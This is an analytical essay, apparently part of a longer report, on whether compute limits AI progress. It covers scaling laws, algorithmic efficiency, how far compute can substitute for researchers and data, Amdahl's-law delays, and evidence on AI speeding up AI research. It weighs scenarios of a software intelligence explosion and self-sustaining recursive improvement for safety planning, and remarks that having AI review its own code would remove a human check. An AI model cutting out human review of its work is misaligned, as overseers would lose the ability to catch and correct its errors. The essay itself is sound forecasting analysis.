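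Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, put the irreducible loss in their experiments at 1.9. A model with a loss of 2.5 gives the correct next token a typical probability of 8%. Halving the reducible part of that loss lowers the total to 2.2 and raises the probability to 11%. Halving it again gives a loss of 2.05 and a probability of 13%, and no amount of compute can raise the probability above 15%.

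An exponent of 0.3 overstates how much compute reduces error, because it is closer to the exponent for model size alone or data alone. Training compute is roughly proportional to the product of the two, and a developer has to increase both. If each had an exponent of 0.3, halving the reducible error would take a model ten times larger and ten times the data, and so a hundred times the compute, which would make the exponent on compute 0.15. Gundlach and colleagues measured 0.093 in their own small models and cite 0.154 from an earlier study. At 0.154, halving the reducible error takes about 90 times the compute, and at 0.093 about 1,700 times.

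The two papers that made scaling laws famous are now history. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI fitted such curves to language models and advised developers to put most of any extra compute into larger models and less into data. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and data should grow at the same rate. Their law has a separate error term for each:

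L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), D is the number of tokens in the training data, and A, B, α and β are constants. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) takes this version as its starting point. The single-term law above describes what happens when a developer divides compute between N and D in the best proportion.

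Later researchers traced the 2020 mistake partly to the small size of the models and to parameters that Kaplan's team had not counted. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at 2023 budgets, the correction was equivalent to having about 3.7 times as much compute. The 2020 curves fitted their data well but were misleading when extended to larger models.

A falling loss is also not yet a capability that somebody cares about. Ho and colleagues link the two sides more directly, with the equation

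capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

Here k is how much capability extra compute adds, and b is the quality of the algorithms. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, because models in one family share the same training recipe and differ mainly in scale. The average is 0.168, so each tenfold increase in compute adds 0.39 to capability, however much compute the developer starts with. The best models have been improving by about 0.55 a year, which would take 26 times as much compute every year if algorithms didn't improve.

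The estimate of k is shaky because it ranges from 0.12 to 0.20 between families, and each family has only four models. At the average value, a developer with GPT-4's algorithms would need about 500 times the compute to match GPT-5. The multiple is about 190 at k = 0.20 and about 6,300 at k = 0.12.

The table converts the same purchase, ten times the training compute with unchanged algorithms, into each unit.

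| Unit | What ten times the compute buys |
|---|---|
| Reducible error, φ = 0.3 | 50% less |
| Reducible error, φ = 0.154 | 30% less |
| Reducible error, φ = 0.093 | 19% less |
| Capability score, Ho and colleagues | 0.39 more, or about eight months of progress at the frontier |
| Time horizon, from the same score | about four times longer |

The last row chains two fitted curves, so its margin of error is larger than either curve's. Even so, the same chips seem to yield a small improvement in prediction error and a large one in task length. These results are consistent because a time horizon grows exponentially with the capability score. A claim of "diminishing returns to compute" therefore needs to specify how capability is measured, and a safety planner should choose the measure closest to the harm. Someone worried about autonomous hacking, for example, would learn more from the length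 of attack a model can finish than from its prediction error.

### Effective compute

Algorithms have improved, so researchers speak of effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If efficiency triples in a year, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP can do what took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP the year before. Researchers don't observe efficiency directly, so they take the growth in capability, subtract what the extra compute explains and call the rest algorithmic progress. Economists measure technological progress the same way, as the growth that labour and capital don't explain. Both estimates include any errors made elsewhere in the calculation.

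The estimates for AI vary widely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* found that the compute needed to reach a given level of pretraining performance fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. Ho and colleagues, using their capability scores, estimated about sixfold, with a range from 1 to 50. The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI.

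| Estimate | What it covers | Fall in compute needed per year | Fall over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | about 3× | 27× |
| Ho and colleagues | Capability scores of leading models | about 6× (1× to 50×) | about 200× (1× to 125,000×) |
| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× | 4,000× to 216,000× |

A developer who needs 10²⁶ FLOP to reach some capability today would need about 4 × 10²⁴ in three years on the first estimate and as little as 5 × 10²⁰ on the last. Running at full speed, 1,000 H100s would take six weeks to perform 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and a single H100 would take six days to perform 5 × 10²⁰.

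The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. MIRI's figure is for catch-up, the compute that a later developer needs to match a capability that somebody has already reached. Distillation, which means training on a stronger model's outputs, helps much more with catching up than with advancing the frontier. Epoch AI's essay on the Chinese developer DeepSeek distinguishes an access effect, by which more people can reach a given level of capability, from a performance effect, by which the best models improve. Planners need the catch-up rate to estimate when many groups will be able to build today's most dangerous systems, but it will mislead them about how much the next large training run will add.

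The same essay describes how DeepSeek's V3 matched or beat Meta's Llama 3 405B with about a tenth of the training compute, and treats this as a normal instance of the trend. At three times a year, a tenfold saving takes about two years, but the two models came out about five months apart. Either the trend was faster than threefold or Llama 3 405B was inefficient for its date. The case shows how much two developers can differ at the same moment in the capability they get from a unit of compute.

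Another part of the gap comes from weak data. Readers of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected on LessWrong that later models may score higher partly because test questions leaked into their training data or because developers tuned them for well-known tests. Others pointed to reasoning models, which use more compute when they answer. The sixfold estimate is fragile too, because the two older Llama families imply gains of four- or fivefold a year while Llama 3.1 implies twentyfold. Ho and colleagues distrust the last figure but found no strong reason to drop it.

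Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten. It also suggests that most of the gain called "algorithmic progress" may come from better data, which would make that name wrong.

Other published numbers are close to the threefold figure, but this agreement is weaker support for any one of them than it seems, because they don't all measure the same thing. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares the threefold figure with a guess of about four from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and an estimate of about three from *The Price of Progress* (2025), another paper led by Gundlach. The last estimate is based on the prices users pay to run models, so it measures the cost of answers, not the cost of training.

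### Gains that depend on scale

Multiplying compute by efficiency assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues tested this. They began with a small Transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, and swapped out one improvement at a time to see how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The whole set, including the switch from older networks, cut it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings would have predicted 21.7, which is too high because the improvements overlap.

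They then compared Transformers with LSTMs, the design that Transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The gap grew because the two designs have different scaling exponents. Suppose, for illustration, that reducible error falls with an exponent of 0.10 for the Transformer and 0.08 for the LSTM. To reach the same error, the Transformer then needs compute proportional to the LSTM's compute raised to the power 0.8, so its advantage grows as the LSTM's compute to the power 0.2. If the LSTM's compute grew 100,000-fold, the Transformer's advantage would grow tenfold without any new invention.

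Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that switching to Transformers improved compute efficiency about 77-fold at 2017 compute budgets and 352-fold at 2023 budgets. Including other improvements, they estimate a total gain of about 3,360-fold by 2023, while *Algorithmic progress in language models* implies a 22,000-fold gain over the same period. For a run of only 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain could be as low as 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, would have delivered over ten years.

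Measured growth in efficiency also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, in which only part of the network works on each token, and suppose that each is trained with more compute than the last. The efficiency of this series grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at about twofold relative to ordinary Transformers. A planner could therefore extrapolate a real historical trend in efficiency that brings no further gain over the models people now use.

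The extrapolation is the weak point, because the largest Transformer in these experiments had about 29 million parameters and the conclusions concern runs of 10²² FLOP. Researchers have also spent far more time tuning Transformers than LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might shrink the gap. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had allowed exponents to change in one version of its analysis and found that they barely moved. Gundlach and colleagues also found almost no change in exponents among the improvements made since 2017, so the dispute is mainly about the switch to Transformers.

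*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) also supports scale dependence, using different tests. It finds that the most important improvements tend to depend on large amounts of compute, and that these did nothing or slightly harmed performance in a small model. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* found a related effect earlier in computer vision. Algorithms appear responsible for nearly all the gain when the target is hard, but only a small part when it is easy.

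*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) replaces the usual rule with an extreme alternative:

usual rule: capability = efficiency × compute

alternative: capability = (the smaller of efficiency and compute) × compute

Suppose efficiency is 10 and compute is 5, in arbitrary units. The usual rule gives a capability of 50, and the alternative gives 25. If researchers then raise efficiency to 100, the usual rule gives 500, but the alternative still gives 25 until somebody builds more chips. Doubling compute to 10 would raise the alternative's result to 100.

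The same paper offers a rival explanation, that developers may have found algorithms that suit large scales because they were scaling up and had little reason to look for others. If compute stopped growing, the alternative rule predicts that better algorithms would add little, while the rival explanation predicts that researchers would turn to methods that work with the compute they have. Past data can't easily show which is right, because compute has grown throughout the period.

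### Trading training for run time

Developers can also use compute to make a model more capable after training. The model can write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or attempt a problem many times and keep an answer that passes a check. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that moving from conventional to reasoning models was worth as much as ten times the pretraining compute, though at a much higher cost per answer.

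The value of repeated attempts depends on whether correct solutions can be recognised. If a model solves a problem one time in three and a program can recognise a correct solution, at least one of three attempts will succeed about 70% of the time, and at least one of ten about 98% of the time. Without a reliable check, nobody knows which of the ten answers to keep. If the model has no chance of solving the problem, more attempts don't help.

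A developer also pays for training once but for run time with every question. Suppose a larger training run costs $100 million more and saves one cent per answer. The developer recovers the extra cost after ten billion answers, so the larger run makes sense for a popular chatbot but not for a mathematician with a single conjecture. The cost per answer of the same capability therefore depends on how often the buyer will use it.

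This trade explains some cases that look like violations of the scaling laws. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier that year. Yet Ho and colleagues score GPT-5 higher, at 2.65 with its reasoning effort set to high, compared with 2.09 for GPT-4.5. At their average rate, closing that gap with unchanged algorithms would take 28 times the training compute. Some of the difference came from better training methods, and some from the compute GPT-5 uses each time it answers.

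Ho and colleagues also found that frontier capability scores grew by about 0.35 a year before April 2024 and 0.69 a year afterwards, and they link the faster progress to reasoning models. An extrapolation made in September 2024 would have been slightly too low within a year. Their method for detecting accelerations raises false alarms 38% of the time on simulated data, so the date is uncertain. Still, it would be risky to rely on a past rate of capability per unit of compute, because developers can change that rate by finding new ways to use compute.

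Ho and colleagues warn that benchmark results often depend heavily on the prompt, the scaffold (the software that runs the model through the test) and how much run-time compute the model is allowed to use. The scores they collected from outside sources generally come from different scaffolds, so part of the gap between two models' scores may come from the scaffolds rather than from training compute.

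### What a solved problem costs

Mathematics is an unusually clean test of how much capability compute provides, because a computer can check the result. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses 68 of the 652 unsolved problems on a website that collects questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. An AI system must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step. None of the 68 had a known solution in August 2026, so a model could not have memorised one.

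Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports the first results. Each of five models had one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, for $218 and $247, and the other four models solved none. Astra's run cost roughly $20,000 in all. Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems at a total cost of over $220,000.

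Spending eleven times as much produced two and a half times as many solutions, and the cost per solved problem rose from $10,000 to $44,000. These figures don't isolate the effect of a larger budget, because Epoch AI also changed the software, tried some problems more often than others and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. Solutions to the three additional problems cost between $363 and $1,384 each, so the $300 limit would have ruled them all out. They could reflect the larger budgets, the repeated attempts, the new software or all three. Separating these effects would require varying one factor at a time, which Epoch AI suggests as future work.

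Astra solved problem 74 in all six attempts, for between $47 and $271 each. It solved problem 1 in two of four attempts, once for $405 and once for $1,384. About 190 attempts were made, and the 14 that succeeded cost at most about $5,400 together, so more than 97% of the money was spent on attempts that produced no proof. Some of that money may have been spent on translating promising ideas into Lean, which can be very laborious. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, its written proof was 18 pages long, and a later version in Lean was 1.2 million lines long.

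A headline price can easily omit the cost of failed attempts. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the blogger Zvi wrote that an earlier set of ten results from Astra was fantastic for $2,000, but that the price should also count failed attempts and part of the cost of developing the model.

The September scores also went out of date quickly. Epoch AI's benchmark page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs. The page gives no costs for these solutions, so they can't extend the price series.

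All of this makes the price of a token a poor guide to the price of a result. The price of a finished task is

price per token × tokens per attempt × attempts per success

Better algorithms and chips lower the price per token. If the threefold yearly gain in *The Price of Progress* continued and nothing else changed, a $300 attempt would cost $100 after one year and about $11 after three. But reasoning models use more tokens per attempt, and harder problems take more attempts. If tokens become three times cheaper and a model writes ten times as many of them, each attempt costs over three times as much. Knowing the token price is therefore not enough to predict what the next proof will cost.

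Gains in efficiency have not freed up compute either. Epoch AI's essay on DeepSeek notes that spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold while algorithms were improving rapidly. Better algorithms make large training runs more attractive because developers get more for the same money, and people find more uses for cheaper services. Epoch AI acknowledges that this could reverse if demand for AI saturates. Spending on computing infrastructure in the United States reached about 1% of national income in 2000, then shrank relative to the rest of the economy. Until something similar happens to AI, a developer that doubles its efficiency is likely to use the gain for larger runs and more customers, unless it has decided beforehand to put some of it into safety.

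## Whether compute can replace researchers, data and time

The efficiency gains described in the previous section came from research, and research takes people as well as chips. Premise 3 holds that no input is a tighter limit than compute. That is true only if a developer with enough chips can make up for a shortage of researchers, data or time.

### How easily one input replaces another

Economists usually describe replacement with a CES function, short for constant elasticity of substitution. Let K be the compute available for research and L the research labour, and set both to 1 at their present level. Then

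research output = (a·K^ρ + (1 − a)·L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much output depends on compute. The elasticity of substitution is σ (sigma), which is unrelated to the S-shaped curve written with the same letter in the capabilities index.

The meaning of σ comes from the choices of a company that wants a given output at the lowest cost. It rents chips and hires people until the last dollar spent on either adds the same output. For the CES function, that happens when

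K ÷ L = (a ÷ (1 − a))^σ × (wage ÷ price of compute)^σ

If the price of compute halves relative to researchers' wages, the company uses 2^σ times as much compute per researcher. With σ at 0.5 it uses 1.4 times as much, so its spending on compute falls relative to wages. With σ at 2 it uses four times as much, so its spending on compute doubles relative to wages.

Suppose a is 0.5 and compute stays at 1 while labour rises from 1 to 10. With σ at 0.5, ρ is −1 and output is 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/10), or about 1.8. This is the harmonic mean from the earlier example of hardware and thinking, so output can never pass 2, however much labour grows. With σ at 2, ρ is 0.5 and output is (0.5 + 0.5 × √10)², or about 4.3, and it has no upper limit as labour grows. The table gives output for other values, with equal weights and fixed compute.

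| σ | Labour × 10 | Labour × 1,000 | Labour × 1 million | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | none |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | about 250,000 | none |

The best case is only 2.4 times the worst with ten times the labour, but more than 100,000 times the worst with a million times the labour. A company's experience of growing its staff a few times over is therefore little evidence of what a million AI researchers would achieve.

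With equal weights the function is symmetrical, so a developer that multiplies its chips by ten and hires nobody also gets 1.8 when σ is 0.5. That would defeat premise 3, except that compute may be able to supply the labour too. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write research labour as

L = human researchers + (A × run-time compute) ÷ c

where A is the efficiency of the algorithms and c is the compute it takes to run an AI system that does one researcher's work. A company whose chips can run 1,000 such systems could run 3,000 once algorithms are three times as efficient, without buying a chip. The quantity c resembles α in Restrepo's model, and it is just as hard to know before somebody builds the system.

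Once such systems exist, researchers stop being scarce, and the question is whether they would run out of chips for their experiments. Much of the literature asks this because of a possible software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve algorithms faster and faster with no new hardware. In Whitfill and Wu's model, algorithms improve at the rate

constant × A^p × (research output)^λ

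The exponent p measures how much past discoveries help with later ones, and λ, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated work among researchers. The condition for an explosion depends on σ. The last column uses invented values of 0.5 for p and a, and 0.8 for λ.

| σ | Condition for an explosion | With the invented values |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | p + λ > 1 | 1.3, so yes |
| Exactly 1 | p + (1 − a)λ > 1 | 0.9, so no |
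| Below 1 | p > 1 | 0.5, so no |

Whitfill and Wu think it fairly implausible that p exceeds 1, because then a fixed number of human researchers would have been enough to set off an explosion. They think the plausibility of the scenario depends on whether σ is above or below 1.

### What AI companies' budgets suggest

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. Taking logarithms of the cost condition above gives a straight line with slope σ, so they measured how much compute per employee rose as compute became cheaper relative to wages.

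Whitfill and Wu had to guess at much of their data. Their headcounts do not separate researchers from other staff. Wages come from company accounts where these exist, and otherwise from job adverts, salary websites and news reports. They estimated compute prices from GPU rental rates and guesses about which chips each company had. The research compute figures are the weakest. The news site The Information reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year. Epoch AI later estimated that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments, though the two estimates may define an experiment differently.

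With raw compute as the input, the estimate of σ is 2.58. At that value, halving the relative price of compute leads a company to use about six times as much compute per employee, so people and chips are close substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu then tried a second version, because findings from tiny models may not hold for large ones, and useful trial runs may have to grow along with the best models. This version replaces raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, which is research compute divided by the compute of the company's main training run. It also includes a multiplier for how well small trials predict large ones. If a trial at a thousandth of full size is a reliable guide, the same chips provide 1,000 times as many experiments as they would at full size. The estimate of σ with this input is −0.10.

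The two estimates conflict because chips became cheaper while experiments became more expensive. Suppose the price of a FLOP halves, the largest training run grows eightfold and wages stay the same. A trial run at 1% of the largest run then costs four times as much as before. If a company responds by spending four times as much on compute per employee, it buys eight times as many FLOP per employee. It seems to have switched readily to a cheaper input, which implies a σ of 3. But it also buys the same number of trial runs per employee as before, at four times the price, so it seems unable to do without them, which implies a σ of 0.

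The estimate of −0.10 has a standard error of 0.18, so it is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the lowest value σ can take in theory. At zero the inputs are perfect complements, and extra labour adds nothing unless the number of experiments rises with it. In the example with equal weights and ten times the labour, output would stay at 1.0 if σ were zero and rise to 4.6 if σ were 2.58.

Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis on parts of the data and with other ways of measuring prices.

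| Version of the analysis | σ, raw compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Since 2020 only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout. That is fair for the near-frontier experiment estimates, but 0.89 is below 1, while the other estimates in its column are above 1. The finding that people and raw compute are substitutes therefore depends on how one prices a chip.

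Whitfill and Wu do not claim to know which version is right. The raw-compute version uses better data but fails a test. If it were correct, accounting for the size of the training run would not change the estimate, but doing so removes the effect entirely. The near-frontier version has a flaw that they acknowledge could make it badly wrong. They fixed research compute at a third of training compute, which in effect assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. This puts training compute on both sides of the equation, so the version's close fit to the data (an R² of 0.98) is weak support for it.

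Whitfill and Wu also caution that most of the variation comes from companies scaling up over time, that the model treats all workers as alike, and that prices and hiring may influence each other. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which they co-wrote a year later, calls the earlier result inconclusive.

### The case for software progress without new hardware

Those who doubt a software explosion have also used estimates of σ from other industries. Oberfield and Raval (2014) estimated it at 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. With equal weights, that value would cap AI progress at about six times its present speed, however many AI researchers worked on it. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a self-described rough note from a research organisation, gives reasons to discount such estimates.

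The factories in these studies typically differ about twofold in their ratio of labour to capital, while AI could multiply research labour by many powers of ten. This gap weakens the evidence for a low ceiling but provides none for a high one. The factory estimates also describe adding workers, while AI systems that do research might become cleverer and faster as well as more numerous. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one.

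Forethought's most important argument is that research needs compute only to run experiments. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability, so software progress increases both inputs to research. Sceptics reply that only experiments near the size of the best models count, and that better algorithms don't add to those. Forethought answers that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of possible experiments near that size has fallen over the past ten years, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed.

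That history is good evidence against a σ of exactly zero, because at zero, running fewer experiments would have slowed progress no matter how many people companies hired. It is weak evidence against a σ of 0.5 or 0.8, because companies were hiring quickly over the same years and the extra people may have compensated. Gundlach and colleagues also found that some improvements help mainly at large scale, which is another reason to doubt that small experiments can reveal everything.

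Forethought also finds such low ceilings implausible. It talked with AI researchers about what unlimited clever labour could do, such as designing better experiments or stopping failures early, and doubts that the maximum speed-up could be below tenfold. A washing machine manufacturer has fewer opportunities of this kind. A CES function also limits output by the scarcest input, whereas AI research may have several routes to the same result, only one of which needs to use little compute.

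Based on these arguments, Forethought estimates that σ is between about 0.83 and 1. It treats values in this range as nearly equivalent until labour has grown by several powers of ten. The first table suggests a larger difference, since a thousandfold increase in labour yields a speed-up of 10 at one end of the range and 32 at the other. Forethought puts the chance of a software explosion despite limited compute at 10–40%, where an explosion means effective training compute grows at least 100,000-fold within a year on existing hardware.

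A σ of 1 removes the ceiling, but that may not be enough. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, look at the returns to research, r, which equal λ ÷ (1 − p) in the notation above. If doubling the research inputs eventually doubles the efficiency of software, r is 1. They estimate it as

r = growth of software efficiency ÷ growth of research inputs

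From 2022 to 2025, software efficiency grew about threefold a year, while OpenAI's compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. Weighting compute at two thirds, roughly its share of research spending, gives an r (the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles) of about 0.96. But if the stock of chips is fixed, doubling AI labour raises total research effort by just 26%. Each doubling of labour then yields only a third of r, or about 0.32 doublings of software efficiency, far below the 1 that an explosion requires.

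Ho and Whitfill also estimated r from the number of published papers, which gave central values above 1. Dividing those by three brings them below 1 too. Yet Forethought, which also considers a σ of 1, thinks returns are "comfortably good enough" for an explosion. The disagreement is therefore about r, for which the data are poor. OpenAI's progress depends on ideas from universities as well as on its own staff and chips. Research inputs at universities have probably grown more slowly, so counting them would raise the estimate of r.

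Experiments could provide better evidence than past budgets. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers random amounts of compute and comparing how much they discover. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes the cheaper option of asking managers at AI companies how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. The managers would need fine judgement, because with equal weights on researchers and compute, doubling the researchers would add 33% to output if σ were 0.5 and 46% if it were 2.

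### Data as a separate limit

The scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues has one error term for model size and another for data. If a developer has no more text, extra compute can only go into a larger model, which does not reduce the data term. If the two terms are equal, unlimited compute would halve the reducible error, and only more or better data could reduce it further.

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, build an economic model on this idea. They combine compute C and data D in a CES function and treat the two as complements, with a σ of about 0.83. They chose this value to reflect scaling laws and did not estimate it from data. Still, the law they start from,

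loss = E + A·C^(−φ) + B·D^(−φ)

leaves little room for anything else. The combinations of compute and data that produce the same loss are the same combinations that produce equal output in a CES function with ρ = −φ. So σ is 1 ÷ (1 + φ), which is 0.83 if φ is 0.2 and 0.77 if φ is 0.3. It is below 1 for any positive exponent. It also doesn't matter how one converts loss into capability, provided that a lower loss always means more capability.

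The constraint is less severe than "complements" may suggest. With equal weights and a σ of 0.83, adding compute alone can at most match the effect of 32 times as much compute and data, which halves the reducible error in the scaling law. A developer far below that ceiling could still gain a lot from chips alone.

Zhang and Zhang cite a forecast that high-quality text will run out by 2028, but developers can also use compute to make new data. Whether this works depends largely on whether a machine can check the results. A model can attempt a million proofs and a computer can keep the ones it verifies, so the supply of training data for mathematics grows with compute. A model that proposes a million treatment plans learns little until patients have tried them, and more compute doesn't make patients recover faster.

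According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, filtering pretraining text looks like a one-time gain, while developers may be able to expand and automate the supply of data for later training. The paper also cites opposing views on how much data matters. One is that most algorithmic progress lets models get more from the same data, so data won't become a bottleneck. The other is that most algorithmic progress is really better data. Ho and Whitfill would test this by varying data and algorithms separately, and would consider a software explosion less likely if most of the gains came from data.

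Some data also comes only from having customers. In Zhang and Zhang's model, a better product attracts more use, which generates feedback that improves the product. If feedback accumulates fast enough compared with how quickly it goes stale, one company ends up dominating the market. A rival with more chips but few users could not recover through compute alone. This result is theoretical, and only their own simulations support it.

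### Waiting time

The CES function does not account for the time research takes. If labour and compute are substitutes, it implies that enough researchers could produce any amount of progress in five minutes. Ho and Whitfill call this implausible, because researchers must wait for experiments to finish and some discoveries have to happen in sequence.

Engineers handle waiting with Amdahl's law, which they first applied to computers with many processors. If a fraction w of a project consists of waiting and the rest becomes s times faster, then

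overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (w + (1 − w)/s)

A ten-week project might spend five weeks on a training run and five on writing code and interpreting results. If AI makes the second part ten times faster, the project takes five and a half weeks, a speed-up of about 1.8. However fast that part becomes, the training run still takes five weeks, so the pace can at most double. A CES function with equal weights and a σ of 0.5 gives the same formula and answer.

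More chips can shorten some waits. If the training run divides perfectly over twice as many chips, doubling the chips cuts the project with fast AI coding from five and a half weeks to three, saving nearly half the time. Without AI, it would have cut the original ten weeks to seven and a half, saving a quarter. AI that speeds up everything else therefore makes compute more valuable.

When each experiment depends on the result of the last, more chips save time only if they make each experiment faster. Otherwise, a team that needs twenty day-long trials in succession needs at least twenty days, because running them all at once would mean choosing the later trials without the results of the earlier ones.

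People are another source of delay. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the constraint at Anthropic as its model Claude wrote more of the code, and that the company called this a textbook case of Amdahl's law. A company could let AI systems review the code instead, but that would save time by removing a human check.

A similar limit applies to the algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers AI that improves only one of two necessary processes. If each process uses 50 units of compute, nearly eliminating the compute used by one cuts the total from 100 to about 50. Progress would look rapid until the improved process used almost no compute, and then it would stall. The paper expects such spurts because AI helps most where checking results takes few resources, as in making a model run faster, and less where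 it takes many, as in designing a new kind of network.

### How much AI has sped up AI research

AI systems were already doing part of the research by 2026, so there is some direct evidence on speed, though most of the striking figures are developers' reports about their own work. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the company used a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. On this scale, an AI leads when it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work and was fully autonomous in none of it.

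Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that the industry has no standard method and that using AI to evaluate the work of AI is risky. Outsiders may be able to check such figures later, as Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to host evaluators from other organisations and give them access comparable to its employees'.

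The share of work that AI leads also differs from the speed of research. If the 26% were a share of working time, and Claude finished that work instantly while everything else took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. Claude probably speeds up some of the other work too, but the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, another Anthropic document, reports no sustained doubling of pace. A large rise in the index is compatible with that.

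Staff estimates of their own productivity are higher. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites Anthropic's system card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, in which staff reported a roughly fourfold gain from using Claude. Technical workers whom METR surveyed reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. METR has found that people estimate such gains inaccurately. METR (2026) also reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey, from a February 2026 risk report, and concluded that the results provided little evidence about the level of risk. It objected to the survey's sample size, framing and broad questions, and thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

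Counts of code don't depend on people's memory, but they measure length, which can grow without the code becoming any more useful. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* for the figure that lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.

Even when AI makes coding much faster, product releases may speed up far less. If AI made a team's coding 2.8 times as fast but its releases only 1.3 times as frequent, Amdahl's law would imply that about 64% of the work of a release is outside the coding that AI speeds up.

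OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. This suggests that the models are at least somewhat useful to its researchers. However, OpenAI did not give the starting share, so the rise could have been from 0.1% to 10% or from 0.01% to 1%.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* combines figures of this kind to ask whether AI progress has become self-sustaining, meaning that it would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and chips stopped growing. The condition is

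returns to research × effect of capability on research × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

The paper puts the returns to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The effect of algorithms on capability is about 6.5 on Epoch AI's published index, so each additional point on the index must raise research productivity by more than about 15% (1 ÷ 6.5).

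Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Research would have had to become roughly ten times as productive over that period for the loop to sustain itself. A fourfold gain, which the paper considers very likely too high an estimate, is about 9% per point, well short of the threshold. A gain of 1.4 to 2 times is only 2% to 4% per point. The paper concludes that the feedback loops were not yet strong enough, although they appeared to be strengthening.

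The conclusion depends heavily on how fast algorithmic efficiency grows. The paper also lists an estimate of tenfold a year, which covers all the methods developers use to improve a model. If that figure replaced threefold, the returns to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to around 7% per point. Anthropic's self-reported fourfold gain would then be enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, but the gains in METR's survey would still be too small. The rapid growth in compute for coding models has the opposite effect, because it means research inputs have been growing faster than threefold, which lowers the returns.

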